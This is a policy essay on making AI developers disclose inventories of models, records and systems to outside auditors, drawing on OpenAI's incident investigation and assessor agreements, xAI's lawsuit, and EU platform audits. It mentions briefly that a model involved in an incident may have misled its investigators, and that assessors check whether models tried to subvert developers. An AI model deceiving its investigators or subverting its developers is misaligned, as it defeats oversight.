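Developers can reasonably cite this as a success. Two planned days became six, and the data improved in less than three weeks without anyone going to court. The investigators thanked OpenAI's researchers for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. But the improvement depended on the investigators noticing the gap and on OpenAI inviting them back. If OpenAI had started by providing an index that listed its record collections and explained how it had assembled each one, the investigators could have asked for the wider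 set in July, although OpenAI was still investigating and might not have had it ready.

Because the visits were short, the investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They found that it made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought a person would probably have made fewer mistakes but could not have got through that much material in the time.

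Wijk and colleagues state at the start of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report contained more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the published one. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and acknowledged that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

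Even an honest evaluator has a reason to be lenient if its next visit requires the company's permission. The evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) work under the same imbalance of power. Legally requiring companies to provide a basic list would not remove this pressure, but evaluators would no longer have to bargain for the facts they need at the start.

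### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord. Altman's September pledge had gone further by promising access like an employee's.

The terms differ considerably between assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and Apollo Research's descriptions of them. Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's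 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce may use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Apollo Research's publication terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring review. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

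OpenAI's terms for access to staff are more restrictive. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, describes a list of employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. An engineer who wanted to mention a model missing from Apollo Research's material therefore could not do so privately.

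Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an assessment is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

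One claim Apollo Research will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide "selected" public and unreleased models. Apollo Research can look for subversion by those models, but it can't support the claim about OpenAI's models in general without knowing which others the company uses. Its right to report questions it couldn't assess is valuable but covers only the gaps it knows about, and an inventory of the models in internal use would reveal the rest.

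### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Developers can also resist compulsory disclosure in court. California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement took effect.

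*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains the two main arguments, the first of which concerns trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without fair payment, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Whether forced disclosure counts as a taking depends partly on whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, going back to January 2022, which helps xAI's argument.

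But a fact is generally a trade secret only if it has economic value because the public doesn't know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published fairly general summaries. If California accepts these, xAI will struggle to show that it has to reveal anything valuable.

Second, xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. Under the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, the government may generally require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, and courts review such rules leniently. xAI wants to limit this lenient review to rules against deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI wants the strictest form of review, California wants the most lenient, and the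 first court chose an intermediate test. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger other AI transparency laws. xAI also argues that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague.

In March 2026 the federal trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. It found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its claims. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. The appeal was still pending in July, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law.

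Courts may be more willing to accept required disclosure to a regulator, at least for trade secrets, because a secret can keep its value if the law limits who sees it. Sokhansanj notes that some AI laws direct disclosures to regulators or let companies redact trade secrets, which reduces the risk of a successful claim. A pre-audit list would also have the advantage of giving developers advance notice if it covered only records made after the law took effect. The law would need to impose similar confidentiality on a private auditor.

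The effect on the compelled-speech argument is less clear. A list of models and dates is factual, but it is not advertising, so *Zauderer* might no longer cover it if the courts narrowed that case as xAI wants. California also defends AB 2013 as a way to give consumers accurate information about what they buy. That purpose can't justify a confidential document that no consumer will read, so a legislature would have to rely on its interest in safety. Negotiated disclosure largely avoids these disputes because the developer agrees to it.

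### How to protect the list

Most security and trade-secret objections concern who can copy, combine or publish the information, and a developer can restrict all three without refusing to disclose it.

The simplest protection is to have the auditor read sensitive entries on site. In the monitoring review, OpenAI staff accompanied the two outside researchers, who used OpenAI's devices and never took them off the premises. An auditor could read an initial list this way before agreeing on the scope, and leave with notes that refer to entries by number. Having staff present is less helpful during interviews, since an employee may not want to name a model missing from the list in front of a colleague.

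The auditor could also divide sensitive material between separate teams, so that the people who learn where the weights are do not learn who can authorise copying them. Reuters says the companies have discussed a related measure, which would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But dividing material within a single audit can make problems harder to find. Northmere's auditor found the weak approval of Osprey by comparing the dates of tests, appointments and internal use, and two teams that each saw half the list might have missed it. At least one senior auditor should therefore see everything, even if only on site.

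A secure enclave offers stronger protection for some tasks. It is a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts data while the machine works on it, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware can also attest, or certify, which code is running. MINT Lab describes a test that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, carried out with Google DeepMind in 2026. AVERI wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without revealing the test questions, and Google wanted to keep the model's weights secret.

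AVERI and Google first approved the code that the enclave would run. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights then went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. When code is too valuable to show, the designers' method splits it into small pieces and restricts the hidden ones to approved operations that can't send data over a network. AVERI could then approve a hidden piece without reading it. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score.

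The pilot did not fully implement this design. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the certificate recording what was running. The model was also small enough to fit on a single chip. The designers cited Nvidia's measurements in putting the extra computation at under 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

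Northmere could also load cluster C's job logs into an enclave, where agreed code would add up the compute and report only the total for each project. The auditor would learn whether the listed runs accounted for the cluster's capacity without seeing how Northmere trains its models. But an enclave can only process what the developer puts into it, so the auditor would still need to know which logs exist.

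The last protection is to name roles and storage categories instead of individuals and addresses. Northmere's list contained no personal names or street addresses, yet the auditor knew whom to interview and which logs to save. The developer could withhold more until the auditor arrived.

| Subject | Entry sent in advance | Detail available only on site |
|---|---|---|
| Head of evaluations | The post, its duties and the date of the last change | Name and contact details |
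| Cluster C | Owned, 20,000 chips, used for training | Address and network layout |
| Osprey's weights | An encrypted store run by the security team | The store's exact location and who can copy the weights |
| Job logs | Logs for cluster C, kept for 90 days | Server name and how to log in |
| Monitoring | One tool, read by the security team | Which clusters it does not cover |

A thief who stole the left-hand entries would learn much less than one who stole Northmere's original list. The auditor would still know about Osprey and could ask Northmere to stop deleting the logs, but it would not learn about the monitoring gap until the first day of the visit. That two-week delay seems acceptable.

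If Northmere changed Osprey's codename between audits, the next auditor might mistake it for a new model and look for tests that took place a year earlier. Each entry should therefore keep the same reference number across audits.

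## How an audit differs from a lawsuit

The idea of a fixed list of disclosures comes from lawsuits, in which two opponents argue before a judge. A private audit usually has neither an opponent nor a judge, so a rule that suits a court may require too little or too much of an AI developer. A regulator's inspection falls between the two, because the regulator may later sue the company it inspects.

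| | Private audit | Regulator's inspection | American civil lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company, by hiring an auditor, sometimes because a law requires it | The regulator, on a schedule or after a warning sign | The person who claims to have suffered harm |
| Who sets the scope | The company and the auditor, by contract | The regulator, within the limits of its statute | The parties, through their claims and defences, with the judge enforcing the limits |
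| Who pays | Usually the company | The public, or the industry through fees | Each side, though the judge can shift some of the cost of discovery |
| What the outsider must show before the company has to answer | Nothing beyond the terms of the contract | That the statute covers the company and the information may be relevant | A valid legal claim, then relevance and a reasonable cost |
| Who settles disputes | Often nobody, unless the contract names a mediator | The regulator at first, then a court if the company still refuses | The judge |
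| What refusal costs | A critical or incomplete report, or the auditor's resignation | A court order, and often a fine | Sanctions, such as paying the other side's costs |
| Where the information goes afterwards | The auditor's files and a report, which may stay private | The regulator's files, and sometimes a case against the company | The other side, and the public record if a party uses it at trial |

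These are typical arrangements, and they can overlap. A regulator may inspect a company while customers are suing it, and the regulator and the customers may both want the private auditor's files. For pre-audit disclosure, the most important differences are what an outsider must show before the company has to answer, and what can happen to the answers later.

### What a claimant has to prove first

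Someone who wants an AI company's records for a lawsuit must usually explain why the records matter before seeing them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) calls this a Catch-22. The claimant needs information about the system to justify access, but the company doesn't have to provide it until the claimant has done so.

Their clearest evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials. They found 24 proceedings in which the two sides fought over access to its source code, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21. In the California case *Chubbs*, the court reasoned that the defence already understood the program's method, which patents and published articles described. But a description of a method can leave out choices the programmers made when they wrote the code.

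In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted the defence access to a genetic analysis program after the defence pointed to a flaw in a similar program called FST. An audit of FST's code had found that it ignored some of the genetic data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. FST's documentation didn't reveal this, and outsiders had the code only because a court in another case had ordered its release.

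These were criminal cases about DNA software, so the figure of 21 in 24 is a poor guide to how often courts would refuse access to a frontier model. But a developer could easily reuse the arguments from them, saying that its system card describes the model well enough or that its own tests have already shown the model to be safe.

Companies and governments also argue that the software had little to do with the decision in dispute. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant wanted records from Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to view applications. The government described Chinook as a display tool, and the court treated the officers' working notes as irrelevant. The government had been deleting the tool's spreadsheets every day. An auditor with a list of systems and retention periods would have known about the deletion from the start, and could have examined what the tool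 did before deciding whether it mattered.

Records are even harder to get if the company that built the system isn't a party to the case, as when a rejected job applicant sues an employer that uses a vendor's hiring software. Courts give outsiders to a lawsuit more protection against demands for their records.

Even claimants who get access may struggle to use it. The New York Times and the other newspapers suing OpenAI used two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up to search its training data for their articles. The Times said the work had taken more than 150 hours. Then all the programs and search results on one of the machines disappeared, and each side blamed the other. According to Cen and colleagues, the court seems to have settled on a search for web addresses and six-word sequences from the articles, which would miss a paraphrase on another website.

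Cen and colleagues propose a test to help judges resolve these disputes. The judge would first ask whether the claimant can't prove the claim now but could with the company's level of access. If so, the judge would compare the request with the minimum access that would let the claimant reproduce the basic facts of the claim. The judge would favour the request if:

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

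The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by the likelihood of that loss. If the request passes, the company may still propose a substitute that is just as useful to the claimant and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

Suppose a publisher claims that a model copied its articles, and it needs at least to query the model. If that access is worth $2 million to the publisher and the risk to the developer is $100,000, the ratio of value to risk is 20. A search of the training data might be worth $30 million and carry a 1% chance of a $100 million loss. That ratio is 30, so the judge would favour the request. A copy of the weights might be worth $500 million but carry a 10% chance of a $2 billion loss, so its ratio is only 2.5. The parties to a real case would probably dispute all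 of these numbers.

An auditor could not pass even this fairly generous test, because it has no claim to prove. When it asks Northmere, the fictional developer, for a list of its internal models, the auditor doesn't yet suspect the company of anything. If the auditor had to justify each question with evidence of wrongdoing, then, like a claimant, it would need evidence that it could get only by asking. Its questions still need some limit, which the standard that the audit applies can provide.

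### The auditor's duty to the public

Some public bodies can already demand records without first showing what a claimant in a lawsuit must show. American tax law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demand records that "may be relevant" to a tax inquiry. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the agency can hardly know whether records are relevant until it has looked at them.

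The case began with a routine tax audit of Amerada Hess, an oil company. The IRS found questionable payments of $7,830 and opened a criminal investigation. It then demanded the files of Arthur Young, the accounting firm that audited Amerada's financial statements. The files included the firm's notes on whether Amerada had set aside enough money for taxes it might still owe. Such notes point to the weakest parts of a tax return. Amerada told the firm not to comply.

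An appeals court protected an auditor's notes from the government because it feared that companies would otherwise keep things from their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and has to present the client's case as favorably as possible. But an independent auditor who certifies a public company's accounts "owes ultimate allegiance" to its creditors, its shareholders and the investing public. The Court called this a "public watchdog" function and saw no reason to keep the notes from the government.

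The Court also doubted that companies would stop confiding in their auditors. If managers held back information, the auditor could not give the accounts a clean opinion, and investors would learn that something might be wrong. Responsible managers would not take that risk to cover up a doubtful tax position.

This is a good argument for making companies tell their auditors bad news, but AI auditors are only partly in the same position as accountants. Accountants have a public role because securities law requires public companies to file audited accounts. An AI evaluator may have no legal duty to anyone except the developer that chose it and helped write its contract.

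A critical report may not harm an AI developer much either. A company that can't get a clean opinion on its accounts will probably have trouble raising money, but customers might keep using a popular model even if its auditor complained about missing records. Until regulators, insurers or large customers insist on a clean report, an AI auditor can't rely on the pressure the Supreme Court described. A legal duty to disclose therefore matters more for AI audits than for financial ones.

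### Justice Scalia's objection

A lawyer's loyalty to the client was also central to Justice Antonin Scalia's objection to the 1993 initial disclosure rule, which covered unfavourable as well as favourable information. Justice Thomas joined his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1993), and Justice Souter joined the part about discovery.

Scalia wrote that American courts rely on opposing parties to develop the facts before a neutral decision-maker, and that a lawyer who had to volunteer damaging information would be using "his professional skills in the service of the adversary". He expected the disclosure rule to add a layer of work to discovery without replacing any of it, and he expected parties to argue about which facts were in dispute and what was relevant to them. He also objected that nobody had properly tested the idea in local courts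 first. Of the 264 written comments on the broader 1991 draft, 251 opposed it, according to *Bold and Persistent Reform* (2017).

The point about loyalty is much weaker in an audit, because the auditor doesn't benefit from the company losing. Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) wrote for a federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* that an independent auditor cannot be its client's adversary. Even a threat of litigation between the two can compromise the auditor's independence and force it to withdraw. So when a company's lawyer helps complete a list for an auditor, there is not yet an opposing side to help.

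Scalia's complaint about relevance counts more heavily against an open-ended promise of disclosure than against a fixed list. Under a fixed list, nobody at Northmere has to decide whether its internal model, Osprey, helps or hurts the company, because every internal model goes on the list. Somebody still has to decide which variants need their own entries, but that depends on a definition, not on whom the entry might embarrass. A promise to provide all relevant information, like the one in the engagement terms of a financial audit, requires someone to judge what is relevant, and that person may well be a company lawyer.

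The objection about loyalty applies again if someone else obtains the list from the auditor. Suppose a customer sues Northmere over faulty code that Osprey wrote. If the customer's lawyers can get the list, Northmere's lawyer will have helped an opponent.

### Whether the duty should be wider or narrower than in court

Developers should perhaps disclose more than parties to a lawsuit do, because an audit is cooperative. A party to a lawsuit can look for unfavourable evidence that the other side left out, with a judge's help. An auditor has weaker tools for this, and also has to reach a fair conclusion about the company rather than win a case.

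A developer should have a wide duty to disclose because it uses an audit to persuade other people to trust it. A company that wants the benefit of a favourable conclusion should have to supply the facts that might prevent one. This is a better reason for the duty than the expectation that both sides will cooperate. Cooperation may fade once an auditor finds something serious, and it doesn't ensure complete disclosure. OpenAI cooperated with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, but the investigators still started with an incomplete set of transcripts.

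One can also argue that developers should disclose less, because an audit lacks the protections of a court. A judge can reject an excessive request or forbid a party from sharing what it learns. In the Deloitte case, the appeals court sent one disputed memo back for the trial judge to review in private and decide how much of it to protect. A lawsuit also has a fairly definite subject, because the claimant has to say what the defendant did wrong. A developer under audit may have none of these protections, and a regulator could later punish it for something it disclosed.

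Because an audit has no judge, there is good reason to set limits in advance with a fixed list of disclosures. The developer then knows that it owes only what is on the list, and a mediator could handle later requests. The lack of a judge does not justify letting developers leave out unfavourable facts, since finding those facts is a large part of the auditor's job.

The risk of later enforcement is harder to address. It seems to be a reason for the law to restrict what other people may do with the list, rather than a reason to shorten it. How strict those restrictions need to be depends partly on what the law already protects.

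### Privilege and waiver

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Work-product protection protects what a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, especially the lawyers' opinions about the case. A company can waive (lose) either protection by showing the material to the wrong person.

In the Deloitte case, Dow Chemical was fighting the IRS over the tax treatment of two partnerships. The government demanded papers from Deloitte, Dow's auditor, including an analysis by a Dow accountant and an in-house lawyer, and a tax opinion by outside lawyers. Dow had shown both to Deloitte because the firm said it could not otherwise give the accounts a clean opinion. The government argued that Dow had waived its protection by doing so.

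Sentelle rejected the argument. A company waives work-product protection by voluntarily showing the material to an adversary, or to someone likely to pass it on to an adversary. Deloitte was not Dow's opponent in the tax dispute, and the accountants' professional code required it to keep client information confidential. He also noted that auditors have great leverage over companies, and that treating such disclosures as waivers might make companies less candid.

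Other courts have applied the protection more narrowly. In *Textron* (2009), a different appeals court held that a company's tax papers were not work product because the company had prepared them to support its accounts, not for a lawsuit. A developer therefore can't assume that work-product protection will cover everything it writes for an audit.

Whether a document stays protected after disclosure also depends on who the auditor works for. In an earlier case, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed expense reports to the audit agency of the Defense Department. The university lost its protection because the department was the most likely opponent in any dispute over those expenses. A developer that showed a legal memo to a public auditor would run a similar risk if the auditor's department could later sue it.

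The auditor's promise of confidentiality has to be firm too. Sentelle's court had previously found a promise to keep material confidential "to the extent possible" too weak. The accountants' code does not cover AI evaluators who aren't accountants, so their contracts would have to contain the promise. This is awkward because researchers are campaigning for evaluators to publish their findings without the developer's approval. A sensible contract would give the evaluator control over its findings but bar it from publishing the developer's legal advice.

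Companies can lose attorney-client privilege more easily in an audit than in a lawsuit. Voluntarily showing a lawyer's confidential advice to any outsider, even a friendly auditor, normally waives it. Some companies have argued for selective waiver, which would let them show advice to the government but withhold it from everyone else. The law firm K&L Gates notes that most courts reject this. In *Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that voluntary disclosure to the government waives privilege "as to the world at large". The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

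Under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge can order that a disclosure connected with a lawsuit does not waive privilege, and other American courts must respect the order. An auditor cannot get such an order because no judge presides over an audit.

Under a federal statute, *12 USC 1828*, a person who gives information to a federal, state or foreign bank supervisor in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege as to anyone else. A bank can therefore show its examiner a lawyer's memo and still refuse to show it to a customer who is suing. The statute does not settle whether examiners can demand the memo, but *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they cannot.

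The history of this provision is a warning to anyone drafting an AI audit law, because even a federal regulator with legal powers had trouble persuading companies that they could safely show it privileged material. Congress passed the provision in 2006, before it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and the new regulator was not at first on the list of protected recipients. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* describes how the bureau's assurances failed to satisfy financial companies. The CFPB's *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012) then gave them similar protection by regulation, and Congress added the bureau to the statute later that year.

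The bank statute doesn't help a developer that shows legal advice to an AI auditor. An AI audit law would need its own provision covering both private and public auditors. A state could solve only part of the problem, because federal courts generally apply federal privilege law to federal claims, such as copyright claims.

Little of this affects the pre-audit list. Names, dates and storage locations are not legal advice, and Northmere would prepare the list for an audit, not because it expected a lawsuit. Privilege is therefore a weak excuse for leaving something off. Northmere could follow Dow, which gave the government a log with the subject of each document it was withholding but kept the lawyers' opinions to itself. For example, Northmere could list "legal memo on Osprey, 2 April, held by the head of legal" without showing anyone the memo. But if the list isn't privileged, a claimant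 or regulator may be able to obtain it.

### Enforcement during or after an audit

In parallel enforcement, an authority investigates or sues a company over facts that an auditor or examiner is also reviewing. Companies fear what happened to Amerada Hess. Without anyone needing to act in bad faith, its routine tax audit became a criminal investigation that extended to its private auditor's notes.

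A frontier developer could face the same sequence. Northmere's list shows no monitoring on cluster C. If a law required monitoring there, the list would be a written admission of a violation, and a regulator that heard about it could demand the auditor's files, as the IRS did. An AI audit law could also require auditors to report some of the illegal acts they detect, as American securities law requires of financial auditors.

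Private claimants could benefit from the list even more than a regulator could, because they lack a regulator's powers. The customer suing over Osprey's code might not know that Northmere kept job logs for cluster C. With the list, the customer could ask for those logs by name and explain why they mattered, which would solve much of the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. This would help people with valid claims, but it would also give Northmere a strong reason to make its next list as vague as possible.

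An AI law could copy a compromise from banking. Bank examiners belong to agencies that can also punish the bank, so what the bank tells an examiner may well lead to enforcement, but other people have a much harder time getting that information. The American Bar Association's *Ten Key Points About the Bank Examination Privilege* explains that examinations are generally not public and that federal courts partly shield the records from parties to lawsuits. Delaware law goes further and, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, bars anyone from obtaining confidential supervisory information for a civil case or using it as evidence in one.

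The alternative is to separate auditors from enforcers completely, so that nothing the auditor learns can reach a regulator. Developers might then be franker, but an auditor that discovered a serious and immediate danger would have to keep quiet about it. The arrangement would need an exception for such dangers, and a developer's lawyers would worry about how far the exception went.

### Whether staff would stop writing things down

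The Supreme Court established work-product protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), partly out of concern that if opponents could read lawyers' notes, much of what lawyers put in writing "would remain unwritten". Developers can similarly argue that engineers who notice that a model is dangerous will not write it down if auditors can read it.

*The 6D effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes companies that avoid discussing risks by email because a claimant could later use the emails to prove that the company knew about the risks. It quotes published advice on how to avoid creating "bad documents". If staff at a frontier developer followed such advice, an auditor could receive a complete list of records and learn little from it.

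However, the post mainly argues that a single email from an employee can make a company much more careful, because the company can no longer easily claim ignorance once a warning is in writing. One of its examples is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), in which Ford had to pay damages over a fatal crash in a Pinto after evidence that its leaders had ignored warnings about the fuel system. Both effects are plausible, but the post supports them with examples rather than data, and it would be hard to measure how many warnings people decide not to send.

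Employees already have a reason to keep concerns out of writing, because claimants in a lawsuit can demand a developer's emails in discovery. A pre-audit list would probably add only a little to that pressure. It would add the most where it makes warnings easy to find, as the entries for written objections to major decisions and for incident files do. An employee who knows that an objection will be listed for outsiders may prefer to raise it in conversation rather than in writing.

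Requiring developers to keep certain records would be better than removing those entries, which are among the most useful to an auditor. If a developer had to record in writing every decision to start using a model internally, including who objected and why, a missing record would itself be a breach. *The 6D effect* similarly recommends that frontier developers have explicit policies on documenting all discussions of risk.

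### Limits on what others can do with the list

Legislators could protect the list in several ways, and the strongest protections would also do the most harm.

| Protection | What it would prevent | What it would still allow | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The auditor publishing the list or passing it on voluntarily | Demands for the list backed by a court | The accountants' professional code |
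| No waiver | Claimants arguing that the developer gave up privilege by showing material to the auditor | Demands for anything that was never privileged, including nearly all of the list | The statute for bank supervisors |
| Bar on civil use | Claimants obtaining the list or using it as evidence | Criminal cases, and demands for the developer's underlying records | Delaware's law on bank supervision |
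| Immunity | Any authority punishing the developer for what it disclosed | Punishment for facts that the developer left out | None of the bank or audit rules above |

Confidentiality and a rule against waiver do the public little harm and remove two of the developers' better reasons for withholding information. The bar on civil use is harder to judge. People with good claims against AI companies already struggle to get evidence, and many of them need what is on the list. But the list would not exist without the audit, and it won't help anyone if developers write it with their opponents' lawyers in mind. The bar seems justified if it covers only the list and the auditor's notes on it, so that claimants can still demand the underlying records from the developer in the usual way.

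Immunity for disclosed violations goes too far, because developers could escape punishment by listing them, and the most reckless company would gain the most. A regulator should be able to act on what an audit reveals, and any rule against using disclosures in civil lawsuits should have an exception for cases about false or missing entries.

Under these rules, the customer suing over Osprey's faulty code could not get Northmere's list from the auditor. The customer could still ask Northmere for records of how Osprey wrote and tested the code, and the judge would decide whether Northmere had to provide them. If Northmere had left Osprey off the list, a regulator could use the list to prove the omission.

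## What regulators in other industries require before an audit or inspection

Regulators in several industries make companies hand over basic facts before an audit or inspection starts, without going to court. The closest precedent for AI developers is an EU rule on audits of very large online platforms, such as Facebook, TikTok and X, and of search engines. The Digital Services Act requires each of them to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it obeys the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce the risks that its service creates for society.

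A platform chooses and pays its auditor, as an AI developer usually does. Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that platform auditors, like AI auditors, started with almost no standards, while financial auditors work with standards that developed over decades.

### What a platform must send first

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) lists what a platform must give its auditor. They can agree on a date, but the platform must provide the information before the auditor performs any audit procedure. The regulation counts choosing the methods as part of an audit procedure, so the auditor should have the information before deciding what to test.

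| What the platform sends | What the auditor learns | What the platform can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Its internal controls for each legal duty, with past and present measurements and the benchmarks it uses | How the company checks its own compliance | Any stricter benchmark that it could have used |
| Its own analysis of the risks of breaking the rules | Where the company expects problems | Everything, if it has never done such an analysis |
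| Its decision-making structures, departments, computer systems and data | Whom to interview and where to look | Names of individuals, how long it keeps records, and systems it considers irrelevant |

The requirement in the last row is the most useful precedent for AI. The platform must disclose "any relevant decision-making structures", the competences of its departments, and "relevant IT systems, data sources, processing and storage". It must also explain its relevant algorithms and how they interact. These are roughly the key personnel, systems and data locations that an AI auditor needs. Google and Meta, which both train frontier models, must already give this information to their platforms' auditors, so they would find it hard to argue that a similar duty for AI is unworkable.

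The word "relevant" limits the duty. In a platform audit, its meaning is fairly clear because the audit concerns one named service and the contract must list every legal duty to be checked. But if an AI law used the same wording and covered only released models, Northmere, the fictional developer, could argue that its internal model, Osprey, was irrelevant and leave it out.

The initial package doesn't limit what the auditor can ask for later. The platform must give the auditor access to all data necessary for the audit, and to its staff, premises, testing environments and subcontractors, without undue delay. The engagement terms of a financial audit are similar, but here the duty comes from law. The contract must name contact points for requests and set out a procedure for disputes, and the auditor must attach the contract to the audit report. The European Commission also says that a platform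 should not use the contract to influence the auditor's choice of tests. OpenAI's exclusions from the Hugging Face investigation would have been hard to reconcile with that.

### What the first audits recorded

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits. X instead hired FTI Consulting, whose report contains a fairly detailed record of missing information.

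X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* covers the year to August 2024. The auditor, FTI, describes starting with a structured request for information for many of the duties it audited. So at least some of what X first provided seems to have been answers to FTI's questions rather than a package X had prepared on its own.

One of the duties was to handle reports of illegal content diligently and not arbitrarily. X told FTI that staff reviewed cases against internal policies and laws. FTI asked for a list of those policies and some samples, but X declined, citing privilege. FTI then cut back its planned tests because it had no baseline to test against, and reached no conclusion on that duty.

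The chance that some of the policies contained legal advice is a poor reason to refuse to list them. In its tax dispute, Dow Chemical gave the government a log of the documents it was withholding, and X could have done the same. FTI would then at least have known how many policies there were and which ones to contest.

FTI also had trouble with records. Platforms must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. FTI wrote in its summary that X does not do this, although its formal verdict on the duty is "No Conclusion". Albert explains that FTI could not verify that X had kept the documents, or even that it had created and indexed them. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. If X had been required to send an index of its risk documents before the audit, FTI would probably have found both problems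 in the first week.

The Commission's rules require the auditor to assess whether the platform is cooperating with the current audit. This could be a good way to expose late or incomplete disclosure, but FTI did not list the duty to cooperate among the obligations it assessed. It noted only that it had less evidence in some areas because X considered some information commercially or legally privileged. Its summary doesn't mention any late delivery of the initial package.

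The auditors withheld most of the other conclusions because the Commission was investigating the companies. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY did not assess for Facebook and six that KPMG did not assess for TikTok. EY reasoned that it could not reach a conclusion because the Commission might have important evidence that EY hadn't seen. EY also wrote that Facebook had "cooperated fully" with its requests related to the investigation.

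If that is right, Facebook could not have filled these gaps by disclosing more. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows an auditor to skip assessing a duty because a regulator is investigating it. FTI assessed X's risk management despite an open investigation and reached negative conclusions. An AI auditor could easily follow EY's example and decline to assess the subjects that worry regulators most, so an AI audit law should explicitly forbid this.

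### When the company's benchmarks become the standard

Platforms must disclose their benchmarks so that auditors can base their audit criteria on them. This part of Article 5 seems to have worked worst. The Act requires platforms to do certain things "without undue delay", for example, without giving a number of days. Facebook disclosed that it interprets this as 72 hours when it handles users' complaints. It treats a user as frequently posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient.

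Publishing these figures is useful. But EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate. FTI was somewhat more independent. For example, it applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions to check whether they were clear.

Holznagel argues that the Commission intended its rules to make auditors use compatible measurements, not adopt the platform's reading of the law. The text is at least ambiguous, since it says auditors define their criteria "on the basis of" the information the platform sends.

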